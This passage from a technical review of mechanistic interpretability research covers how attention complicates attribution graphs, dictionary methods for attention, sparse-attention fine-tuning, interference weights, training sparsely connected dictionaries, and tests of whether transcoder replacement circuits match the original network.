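In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues split each attention head into two halves. The first sets where the head reads. To update token $t$, the head turns that token's vector into a query and the vector of each token $s$, up to and including $t$, into a key. It then scores each pair by a dot product:

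$$\text{score}_{ts} = (W_Q x_t) \cdot (W_K x_s).$$

A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which gives positive weights $A_{ts}$ that add up to 1. The second half sets what the head copies, using the value and output matrices:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_O W_V\, x_s .$$

Attribution graphs trace latents through this second formula, with the weights held constant.

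Suppose an attention head can read from two tokens, which would contribute 10 and 0 to a later latent if each received full attention. Their attention scores are 2 and 0, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12 and the later latent receives 8.8. If the first token's score came entirely from a "correct answer" latent, removing that latent would make the weights equal and the later latent would receive only 5. A graph with frozen attention holds the weights fixed, so it doesn't attribute any of this difference to the "correct answer" latent.

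Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. In the graph, latents on the letter B and just after it lead to the output "B", which shows how the model copied the letter but not how it picked 1945. They say they found many prompts where this gap made their graphs essentially useless, and that they chose case studies where it mattered less. The published graphs may therefore make the method look more widely applicable than it is.

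### Why dictionaries fit attention badly

A transcoder latent depends on one vector along one direction, but an attention score depends on two vectors, so its natural parts are pairs of latents. If 100 latents are active at each of the two tokens, one score in one head has 10,000 such pairs.

Heads are also poor units of analysis. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do several unrelated jobs. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three jobs. It links the two tokens of a year (such as 1 and 776), links the pieces of a long word, and links each line break to an earlier one. Because a head can write in many directions, later blocks can distinguish these jobs without using the outputs of other heads.

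One job may also be spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it with multi-token transcoders. Each latent reads at one token and writes at another, using a learned mixture of the layer's recorded attention patterns to connect them. When the group limited each latent to one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active latents for the same error. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. But in May 2026 Luger and colleagues at the same company wrote that they still had no confirmed example in a real language model. Mixtures of heads describe attention more compactly, but nobody has yet found a behaviour that can be understood only by looking at several heads together.

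### Dictionaries for what attention writes

The simplest approach is to train an ordinary SAE on a layer's attention output. Kissane and colleagues did this for every layer of GPT-2 Small, using the heads' concatenated outputs before the final projection. The SAEs recovered 76 to 99% of the loss with about 20 active latents or fewer, and they judged 80% of sampled latents interpretable. In an SAE they trained on a two-layer model, one latent predicts "board" by *induction*, repeating whatever followed the current word earlier in the text. It activates on "black" when the text has already mentioned a blackboard.

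Because the heads' outputs sit side by side, one can calculate how much each head and each earlier token contributed to a latent, but this calculation also takes the attention weights as given. Jermyn and colleagues added such latents to attribution graphs and found them less useful than they had expected, since one could often guess the latents from the original graph. Multi-token transcoders also take the attention weights as given, because they reuse the model's own attention patterns.

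He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the whole attention layer instead. Pythia-160M has 12 attention heads per layer, and their replacement has about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active at each token. Each small head copies along a single direction. In a version for Llama 3.1 8B, three of these heads carry the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits 4, 5 and 6, and one to last digits 6, 7 and 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

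The small heads compute their own attention weights, so this method could in principle explain where they read. But accuracy fell sharply when He and colleagues shrank the queries and keys, so they kept these at their original 64 dimensions and had groups of 64 small heads share them. The method therefore made what each head copies much simpler without simplifying the rule for where it reads.

### Splitting a score into pairs of latents

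Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, work on the scores directly. They train an SAE on the residual stream, rewrite both vectors as sums of latents and multiply out:

$$\text{score}_{ts} = \sum_i \sum_j z_i(x_t)\, z_j(x_s)\; d_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Here $z_i$ is a latent's activation and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. If a query latent has activation 2, a key latent has activation 3 and the combined weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Researchers then read the list of contributions from largest to smallest.

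Researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge in the graph. This is hard to compute with transcoders because there are so many possible routes between latents. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any of the heads or straight along the residual stream at each layer, so two latents four layers apart have at least $13^4 = 28{,}561$ routes between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But this makes links through an MLP nonlinear again, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

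On the World War II question, the heads that copied the letter had high attention scores for option B because of "correct answer" latents on its tokens. These latents raised the scores even without a matching query latent, and raised them further when the text called for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the latents on option B and adding them to another option, only where the heads compute their keys, changed the model's answer. The graph still doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide most of that step.

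Another example shows why it matters which head carries an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, similar latents on "banana" feed the answer, so the edges alone don't explain the difference. One set of heads carries these edges when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" latent and added a "red" one in these heads' queries, the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. An ordinary attribution graph adds all heads together, so it doesn't show which set carried an edge.

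A list of pairs explains one score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the other tokens' scores. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the latents that kept a head from reading elsewhere. A list for one prompt also doesn't give a general rule. For the head that links the two halves of a year, the top pair was "1" and the three digits after it, but Luger and colleagues found that the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

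Some researchers have tried to reduce the number of pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes earlier work by Wynrow and Sharkey, who learned a sparse mask to pick out matching latents. It also proposes a method that finds small interpretable subspaces of queries and keys without training a dictionary. Jermyn and colleagues trained latents so that each query latent could interact with only one key latent. With one direction per latent, they struggled to reproduce the attention patterns using a reasonable number of active latents, and roughly 1,000 induction latents accounted for nearly all of what they could reproduce. Together with He and colleagues' failure to shrink the queries and keys, this suggests that where a head reads may depend on multidimensional objects, which a standard dictionary would break up.

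Tools for tracing both halves are now public. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs combine transcoders with He and colleagues' small heads and list the pairs of latents behind each head's attention.

### Latents that steer attention

One can also look for latents that affect attention in general. For each head in the next layer, Liu and Deng used their weight-based method to compute the attention score between every pair of latents in a dictionary. They then applied softmax as if each latent were a token. They called a latent a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, the ten keys it attended to most received over 95% of its attention. They called a latent a *key hub* if the ten queries that attended to it most gave it, on average, over 25% of their attention.

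To test these labels, they removed latents from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on the text that activated each one most. They matched each with an unlabelled latent that was active at the same token and had a decoder vector of similar length. Removing a query specialist changed its head's attention a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its match, depending on the test. For key hubs, the ratio was 9 to 37. A graph with frozen attention has no edges for these effects, so pruning could delete a latent whose main role is to influence where a head attends.

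Such latents may also be hard to label from their output. In most layers of Gemma 2, latents that promote a coherent group of words had lower attention scores than other latents. But in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, latents that recognise particular input words could have higher scores than the rest. The number of specialists in Gemma 2 rose and fell every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text.

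The method finds candidates more reliably than it explains attention on a real prompt. The calculation has single latents compete for attention, but in a real prompt the tokens compete, and each token carries many latents at once.

### Training attention to be sparse

If a head reads from very few tokens, there is much less to explain. In December 2025, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned existing models to use as few attention edges as possible. (An attention edge here is one token reading from another through one head.)

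Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so penalising the weights would leave many tiny ones. The group therefore put a gate on every edge. With query $q_t$ and key $k_s$, the gate is open with probability

$$p_{ts} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_t \cdot k_s}} ,$$

and a closed gate removes the edge completely. The remaining weights keep their size, so a head whose gates are all closed at a token copies nothing there. Training minimises the expected number of open gates under a limit on the model's loss:

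$$\min \sum p_{ts} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L} \le \tau .$$

Training puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below the limit $\tau$, and more weight on prediction when the loss is above it. The group also found it helpful to penalise differences between the new model's predictions and the original's.

| Model | Original loss | Loss limit | Text length in training | Attention edges kept |
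|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 64 tokens | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 512 tokens | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits, so they did slightly worse than the originals. The sparse OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. With 64 tokens, a head has 2,080 possible edges, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Keeping 0.22% of these edges leaves about five.

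The researchers then looked for circuits by ranking individual heads or edges and keeping the fewest that preserved 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that involved copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Across all tasks, sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Sparse models have so few edges that some reduction in the number their circuits use is almost automatic. The models as a whole lost an even larger share of their edges than the circuits did, so many of the lost edges had presumably mattered little for these tasks.

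Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on both versions of GPT-2 and made ten attribution graphs. For each edge between latents, they froze one attention component at a time and measured how much of the edge disappeared. Accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model, and 16.1 times fewer token pairs within heads. Because closed gates contribute exactly zero, the analysis took minutes per graph instead of hours. This makes it practical to keep transcoders, which Kamath and colleagues had given up partly because there were too many routes to follow.

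On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the link from the "large" latents to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. With only five heads to examine, the researchers could also trace the queries and keys. The keys came mostly from latents for "opposite" and "large", and the queries from latents for text in quotation marks or brackets.

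### The original model or a simpler one?

These circuits belong to the fine-tuned model, and two models can give the same answers while attending quite differently. For example, Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention edges. Both got the sums right. In the sparse one, the first layer attends to the digits to be added, and the second attends to the carried digit only when there is one. In the other, attention is scattered across the whole sum. Someone who studied only the sparse model would learn a way to add, but not how the other model does it.

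Fine-tuned models should resemble their originals more closely than this, since they start from the same weights. But the training compares only the models' predictions, so the weights can change. The paper's abstract suggests that much of attention's computation is redundant. The experiments show that a model can work without most of its attention edges after retraining, but not whether the original relied on them.

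The "opposite" circuit is somewhat reassuring, because Kamath and colleagues had found similar heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku without making its attention sparse. But this is only one example, with a different model and a French prompt. A more direct test would be to take the nine copying heads found in the sparse GPT-2 and switch them off in the original model. If the original could still copy, the sparse circuit would have missed other heads that do the same job.

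Developers could avoid the problem of transfer by deploying the sparse model itself, since they would then be explaining the model that people use. They would have to accept a loss 0.02 to 0.04 higher and check that the model still works on texts longer than the 64 or 512 tokens used in fine-tuning.

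## Can the parts be trained to have few connections?

To read a network like a program, we would need a wiring diagram that holds for every input, and ordinary dictionaries don't give one. Their training doesn't reward latents for depending on few others, so each latent typically depends slightly on many earlier ones, and these weak links can add up to a large effect. Many of the strong links are interference weights, which do nothing useful.

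### Why interference weights appear

Superposition produces interference weights even when the dictionary is perfect. Take the directions for "French", "legal" and "verse" again, which lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Suppose one layer writes these features and a later layer only needs to read each one back. Three connections of weight 1 would be enough. But the dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so the other six virtual weights are −0.5 instead of zero. More generally, if $n$ unit vectors share $d$ dimensions, the average squared dot product between different vectors is at least

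$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)} .$$

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the unwanted weights therefore have a root mean square of at least 0.2.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained toy networks of this size from two different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. On a more complicated task, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The researchers call their results very preliminary, but suspect that interference is the main obstacle to analysing a network across all inputs.

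### Reading the weights of ordinary dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues got a readable wiring diagram by restricting themselves to addition. They ran 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the latents active on at least ten of them. In their 18-layer model, they mapped the virtual weights among 2,931 latents. Most of the connections made sense. Latents that detect one of the numbers (say, one ending in 6) feed latents that detect a combination (one number ending in 6 and the other in 9), and these feed latents for a property of the sum (ending in 5). The virtual weights show that this arrangement, already seen in the attribution graph for 36 + 59, applies to many sums.

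The combination latents are necessary. If a latent's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

If a latent fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the latent also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no latent can detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

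Much of this result came from choosing a narrow topic, which removed most of the latents that never interact. A researcher would have to repeat this for every topic.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, instead tried to clean up a whole model with one layer, no normalisation and 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents on the model's MLP and computed all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

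The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. Large weights can also be misleading because their effects cancel. One latent responds to line breaks, yet its largest positive weights come from token positions. Position reaches the latent both directly and through attention, and the two contributions add up to nearly the same number at every position, so position barely affects when the latent fires.

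Turner and colleagues then estimated how much each weight changes the output probabilities and removed the weights with the least effect. Removing 70% raised the loss by 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 and still left about 50 million of the 331 million weights, 17 times as many as the model has parameters. When they kept only 1% of the weights, the model performed much worse.

A better filter would probably not help much. In a random sample, 48% of the weights improved the model's predictions on average, though many only slightly. The group estimates that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit, but this estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so it may be too optimistic about removing many together. They conclude that the model is still dense when described with these parts, and that finding better parts is more promising than improving the filter. They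 did not train their transcoder to favour latents with few connections, so the result leaves open whether such latents exist.

### Choosing directions by their connections

Two years earlier, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research had already tried to find parts that interact sparsely. *The Local Interaction Basis* makes the simplifying assumption that a network has no more features than dimensions. It should then be enough to find the right set of axes for each layer, without an oversized dictionary. The method works backwards from the last layer:

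1. Rotate the layer's activations onto their principal components, drop the directions that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Calculate how each direction in the next layer responds to small changes along each direction in this one, over many inputs.
3. Rotate again to line up with the main patterns in these derivatives (their singular vectors), and drop the directions that the next layer ignores.

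Bushnaq and colleagues hoped that this would give few connections, but had no proof that it does so over a whole dataset. They tested it by removing the weakest connections until the network's performance fell. A small image classifier needed only 25 connections between each pair of layers to stay within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy, fewer than it needed with principal components alone. They also found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles. When they set it to the right value for each image, accuracy rose from 48% to 55%.

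It did not work on language models. In GPT-2 Small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the connections between layers before the loss rose by 0.1, only slightly more than with principal components. A rise of 0.1 is already quite large, and the remaining connections were still too many to read. They could interpret a few directions that track a token's position, but not most of the others.

The dense connections were in attention and the MLPs, not in the normalisation steps. The researchers had given the normalisation scale its own node, and nearly all the other edges through those steps were then one-to-one. They suspected that a language model does have more features than dimensions, contrary to their starting assumption.

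### Penalising derivatives

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the oversized dictionaries and adds a penalty on connections. Farnik and colleagues train two Top-k SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. If $z_j$ is a latent before the MLP and $z'_i$ a latent after it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial z'_i}{\partial z_j} \right| .$$

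The table of all these derivatives is called the Jacobian. In the earlier example with two neurons, a latent for Polish surnames had an effect of 2, −2 or 0 on a later latent, depending on which neurons were already active, so the penalty for that link is $2\lambda/k^2$ on some tokens and zero on others.

With 32,000 latents on each side, there are about a billion derivatives per token. But only $k$ latents on each side are active, so with $k = 32$ at most 1,024 of them matter. Farnik and colleagues also worked out a formula that gives those derivatives without a separate backward pass for each latent. As a result, training a pair of SAEs on a small model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE.

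On Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives while only slightly reducing accuracy, and the latents were about as interpretable as before. A stronger penalty made the reconstructions worse, almost entirely in the SAE on the MLP's output.

To test whether the derivatives also predict the effects of larger changes, the group subtracted 1 from latents whose typical value was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the derivative predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly. This makes the derivatives a good measure of links through one MLP, though presumably many of the pairs had almost no link.

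The more serious problem is that the penalty applies to each token separately. A latent can have one strong link on every token and still depend on thousands of others over the whole dataset. In the made-up network that stores the numbers 0 to 99, if the dictionary has one latent per digit, "even" has five connections, and on the number 46 its derivative with respect to "ones digit 6" is 1. If the dictionary has one latent per number, "even" has fifty connections, but its only nonzero derivative on 46 is 0.71, because the latent for 46 spreads its unit length over both digits. So the sum of the derivatives is smaller for the dictionary with ten times as many connections.

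The method also handles only one MLP at a time, and Farnik and colleagues had not yet adapted it to the gated MLPs in most recent models.

### Sharing latents between layers

A feature that persists in the residual stream should need only one link from each layer to the next. Separately trained SAEs may represent it with one latent at one layer and several at the next, which creates extra links. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with *Staircase SAEs*, which share one dictionary divided into equal blocks. The first SAE uses one block, the second uses two, and so on. Each SAE has its own biases, so it can switch off unneeded latents.

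One way to compare designs is to keep only the strongest $n$ connections between two SAEs and measure how far the predictions move from the original model's. Repeating this for many values of $n$ gives a curve, and the area under it is the absolute score, where lower is better. Dividing that score by the number of possible connections gives a relative score.

The experiment used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The model had Dynamic Tanh instead of LayerNorm, because LayerNorm links all the entries of a vector, and computing the derivatives for Jacobian SAEs then took too much compute. Across the MLPs, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5% better in total than ordinary Top-k SAEs, but they did better in only the two middle layers.

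Staircase SAEs improved the relative score across transformer blocks by 63%, but this number is misleading. Because their dictionaries grow with depth, they have many more possible connections than Top-k SAEs:

| Transformer block | Possible connections, compared with Top-k | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times as many | 7% better | 53% better |
| Second | 6 times | 65% worse | 73% better |
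| Third | 12 times | 107% worse | 83% better |
| Fourth | 20 times | 126% worse | 89% better |
| All blocks | – | 29% worse | 63% better |

In the last three blocks, the relative score improved only because Fillingham and colleagues divided by a larger number. They note that adding inactive latents can inflate this score. The absolute score is more relevant because someone reading the circuit has to follow the connections that matter, however many others were possible. Across MLP blocks alone, the absolute score improved by 19% in total, but all of this came from the first block. The group also reports a 39% improvement in the relative score in GPT-2 Small, but we can't tell from this whether the circuits became simpler.

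### Giving each neuron one main input

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) deals with latents that contribute to the input of the same MLP neuron. Suppose two latents contribute 2 and −1.5 to the input of a ReLU neuron. Separately they would produce outputs of 2 and 0, but together they produce 0.5, so one can't understand either without the other. If the contributions are 2 and −0.1, the output is 1.9, so considering only the larger latent gives nearly the right answer.

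The paper therefore measures interaction by the inputs from all latents except the largest. If latent $j$ has activation $u_j$ and writes along $d_j$, and neuron $k$ reads along $r_k$ and writes the vector $o_k$, the latent's interaction at that neuron is proportional to

$$\lVert o_k \rVert \; \lvert u_j\,(r_k \cdot d_j) \rvert .$$

Training can penalise the same inputs from latents to neurons. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the latent that contributed most to a neuron supplied 30% of its input without the penalty and 60% with it, measuring contributions in absolute value. Reconstruction error barely increased.

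In another test on the model's middle layer, the researchers kept only the largest latent at each neuron. A crosscoder with a moderate penalty retained 63% of the performance it had with all its latents, compared with 10% for one without the penalty. A crosscoder with a stronger penalty performed only about half as well as an ordinary one, even with all its latents.

This makes it easier to see what a neuron does on a given token. But a different latent can be the largest on the next token, so the neuron may still depend on hundreds of latents overall. The crosscoder also had only 1,536 latents, and the penalty does not cover attention or normalisation.

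### Masking the virtual weights

In 2025, Jacob Drori trained dictionaries in which two latents are either connected on every input or never connected. Each layer has a cross-layer transcoder for the MLP and an SAE for the attention output. Every virtual weight $V_{st}$ from a latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ gets a mask $M_{st}$, which is 0 or 1. Leaving aside biases, the later latent's activation is

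$$\tilde{z}_t = \sigma\Big( \sum_s M_{st}\, V_{st}\, \tilde{z}_s \Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the dictionary's activation function. The masks are learned. Each has an adjustable number that a sigmoid function turns into a value between 0 and 1, and the connection exists if this value is above 0.5. Because a sudden switch from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, training uses the gradient of the smooth value instead.

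Each training step runs the dictionaries twice. In the ordinary pass, they read the model's real activations. In the masked pass, each latent gets its input only from the earlier latents it is connected to, and the original embedding, which Drori left connected to everything. The loss has four terms:

- **Ordinary reconstruction:** the error in the ordinary pass.
- **Masked reconstruction:** the error in the masked pass.
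- **Faithfulness:** a term that keeps the masked pass close to the ordinary one.
- **Connections:** a penalty on the masks, which removes links.

If training used only the masked pass, errors in early layers would corrupt the input to every later layer and make training unstable. The dictionaries might also learn to produce the right activations through steps quite different from the original model's. The ordinary pass makes this less likely because its latents take real activations as input.

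Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and varied the penalty to get different numbers of connections. The reconstruction error fell as the median number of connections per latent rose, but it levelled off well above the error of ordinary dictionaries. The masked pass leaves out the error terms even when every connection is allowed, so errors accumulate from layer to layer.

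Many latents also died during training. About as many died in the ordinary pass as in dictionaries trained without masks, so the basic training set-up was probably the cause. More were dead in the masked pass, which suggests that the masks caused an additional problem.

In a run with about 100 connections per latent, many latents and their strongest connections were interpretable. One latent, with 169 connections, responded to capitalised words after "of". Others responded to function definitions or to tokens after the letter "m", but Drori could find no pattern in at least one. Drori doubted that these circuits were more informative than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs, but had not compared them. Drori expected obvious gains only below about 20 connections per latent, and the results hardly changed Drori's opinion of the approach.

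Memory is another obstacle. Each dictionary has about 4,096 latents, so the masks between two dictionaries need 16.8 million entries. With two dictionaries at each of six layers, the masks need about a billion entries in total, for a model with 70 million parameters. Drori suggests first using how often latents are active together to find perhaps 1,000 candidate connections for each latent, then learning masks only for those.

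The masked model also relies on a run of the original model for its attention weights and normalisation scales. As in an attribution graph, one part may therefore still affect another through those weights or scales even if no connection links them. The masks don't simplify the rule that determines where heads attend.

### Soft penalties or exact masks?

A penalty on the size of links does not reliably produce fewer of them. One link of strength 1 incurs the same penalty as a hundred links of strength 0.01, and the hundred weak links can have the same total effect. After training, the researcher still has to choose a threshold, and links below it are left out of the diagram even though they remain in the computation. A masked model has already learned to work without its missing links, so its diagram needs no threshold. The diagram can also include inhibition, which filters based on latents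 being active together tend to miss.

Exact masks are harder to train, and one fixed set of connections has to work for every input. Feature splitting makes this especially difficult, because a later latent that responds to animals may need a separate connection from every animal's latent. Penalties on derivatives adapt to each token and take less computation for a single MLP, but the amount needed rises quickly when they cover a whole network. One commenter on Drori's post had considered such a penalty but had not got far, partly because of the computation it would need.

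### What would show that sparse wiring exists?

Training can always remove connections by accepting more error, so a low connection count alone does not show that a network has sparse wiring. The shape of the curve of error against connections per latent is more informative. If the wiring is sparse, the error should drop steeply over the first ten or twenty connections per latent, then stay close to the error of an equally good dictionary with no masks. Drori's curves do level off, but dead latents and accumulating errors make it hard to tell how many connections the network itself requires.

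A network with random weights would be a useful control, as it was for Jacobian SAEs. If training the network makes its wiring sparse, the random network should need many more connections to reach the same relative error. Counting the connections a mask keeps would avoid an objection to the Jacobian comparison, that derivatives can shrink without the computation becoming sparser. Two dictionary training runs with different random seeds should also produce similar connections as well as similar latents. Otherwise, the wiring may come from the dictionaries rather than the network.

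The most direct test would be to change the original model's activations along one latent's direction, let attention and normalisation respond, and check that the latents not connected to it hardly change. If they do change, the diagram has left something out. A failure to find sparse connections would be harder to interpret, because even if well-trained masks needed hundreds of connections per latent, the network might be sparsely connected when divided into parts of another kind.

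## Does the rebuilt circuit compute what the network computes?

A diagram with few connections can still describe the wrong computation, because different computations can produce the same output, as different sorting algorithms do. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers underestimated this problem when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what an activation contains, so badly chosen latents make the network harder to understand but don't misrepresent how it works. A transcoder describes a computation, and even with interpretable latents and a small error on ordinary text, it can reach its answers differently from the MLP and go wrong on unusual text.

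Researchers look for three kinds of match between a replacement model and the original:

- **Outputs.** They run both models on the same text and compare the predictions. The 50% match between Anthropic's largest CLT and its 18-layer model is a result of this kind.
- **Responses to interventions.** They make the same change inside both models and compare the effects.
- **Intermediate steps.** They check that the original computes each step in the circuit and uses it for the next one. This requires either a network whose workings they already know or an experiment that breaks one particular step.

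Even when a replacement layer produces accurate activations, the rest of the network may not produce the right predictions from them. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes transcoders that make a base language model imitate a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers tested mixed networks, with some layers from the imitation and the rest from the reasoning model. When they left out one term of the training loss, the error in the activations stayed low, but the mixed networks' predictions moved much further from the reasoning model's.

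An intervention that reproduces a known effect can also mislead. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used open models and open CLTs to repeat Anthropic's experiments on how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme. It reproduced the shape of the published curve of intervention effects, but found no latents for the planned word at the line break, where Anthropic had found them. Such latents may exist only in larger models. The conclusions also depended on how the researchers chose the latents. Comparing decoder vectors identified latents involved in producing the rhyme word, while attribution identified latents that seemed to be involved in planning.

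### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the degree to which a replacement model works in the same way as the original. Their broadest test of it does not depend on any particular circuit:

1. Build the local replacement model for a prompt, which at first agrees exactly with the original.
2. Make the same change to both models at one token. It can be a change to an earlier latent, a step along a latent's encoder direction or a step in a random direction.
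3. At each later layer, subtract the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones. This gives the effect of the change in each model.
4. Compare the two effects by their cosine similarity and by the squared error relative to the size of the true effect.

One layer after the change, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a relative error of about 0.4. Even if the replacement model predicted the best possible size for each effect, a cosine similarity of 0.8 would leave an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Most of the early error is therefore probably in the effect's direction rather than its size.

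The errors compound over later layers. The direction gets gradually worse, while the size can become extremely inaccurate. The group suspects the frozen normalisation scale, which cannot increase to dampen a large change. Both models used frozen attention weights in this test, so the test cannot reveal errors from freezing attention.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but after several layers their effects had slightly less accurate directions and much less accurate sizes. Separate transcoders for each layer had cosine similarities close to those of the CLTs. Their relative error was lower one layer after the change, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest transcoders. These results don't clearly favour either design, and they don't show which steps a replacement model gets wrong.

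The group did notice one case, the Copenhagen example, where the CLT's graph may be missing a step of the original computation. The graph from separate transcoders also shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two kinds reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT's graph shows neither interaction.

### A network with a known middle step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and three co-authors, demonstrates the same fault in a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes

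$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The group set the weights themselves instead of training them. The first MLP layer has four neurons, two for each XOR:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

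The second layer has a single neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

For the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$, $d = 1$, both pairs differ, so the answer should be true. The first layer gives $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$ and $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are both $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 0$. The second layer gives $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$. If $c$ changes to 1, the second pair no longer differs, so $h$ is 0 and $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$.

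The group trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second layer. It used only eight latents in the first layer, with about two active on each input. Four of these activate on the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activate when one of the XORs is false, and cancel the matching intermediate values.

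A simplified version shows how one step can be enough. The latent

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$$

has the value $4 - 3 = 1$ on the input above. On every other input the first four terms add up to at most 2, so the latent is off. Four latents like this, one for each true case, give the right value of $i$ for all 16 inputs without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

The difference appears if we erase $e$ and $h$ after the first layer has written them. The original network's second layer then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$, and the answer changes from true to false. Nothing in the CLT's circuit reads $e$ or $h$, so the circuit predicts that the answer will stay true. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the middle step. Their second-layer latents read only from the four intermediate values.

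The usual scores would not reveal the problem. This CLT makes no errors on the 16 inputs, so its attribution graphs would need no error nodes and would get perfect completeness scores.

### Why training favours the shortcut

A CLT latent can write to every later layer, and once it is active, writing to one more layer adds little or no penalty. A Top-k CLT adds none, because it limits only the number of active latents. The JumpReLU version penalises the length of a latent's decoder vectors, but it joins them into one long vector before measuring the length. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers gives a joined length of $\sqrt{9} = 3$, whereas nine separate latents would have a total length of 9.

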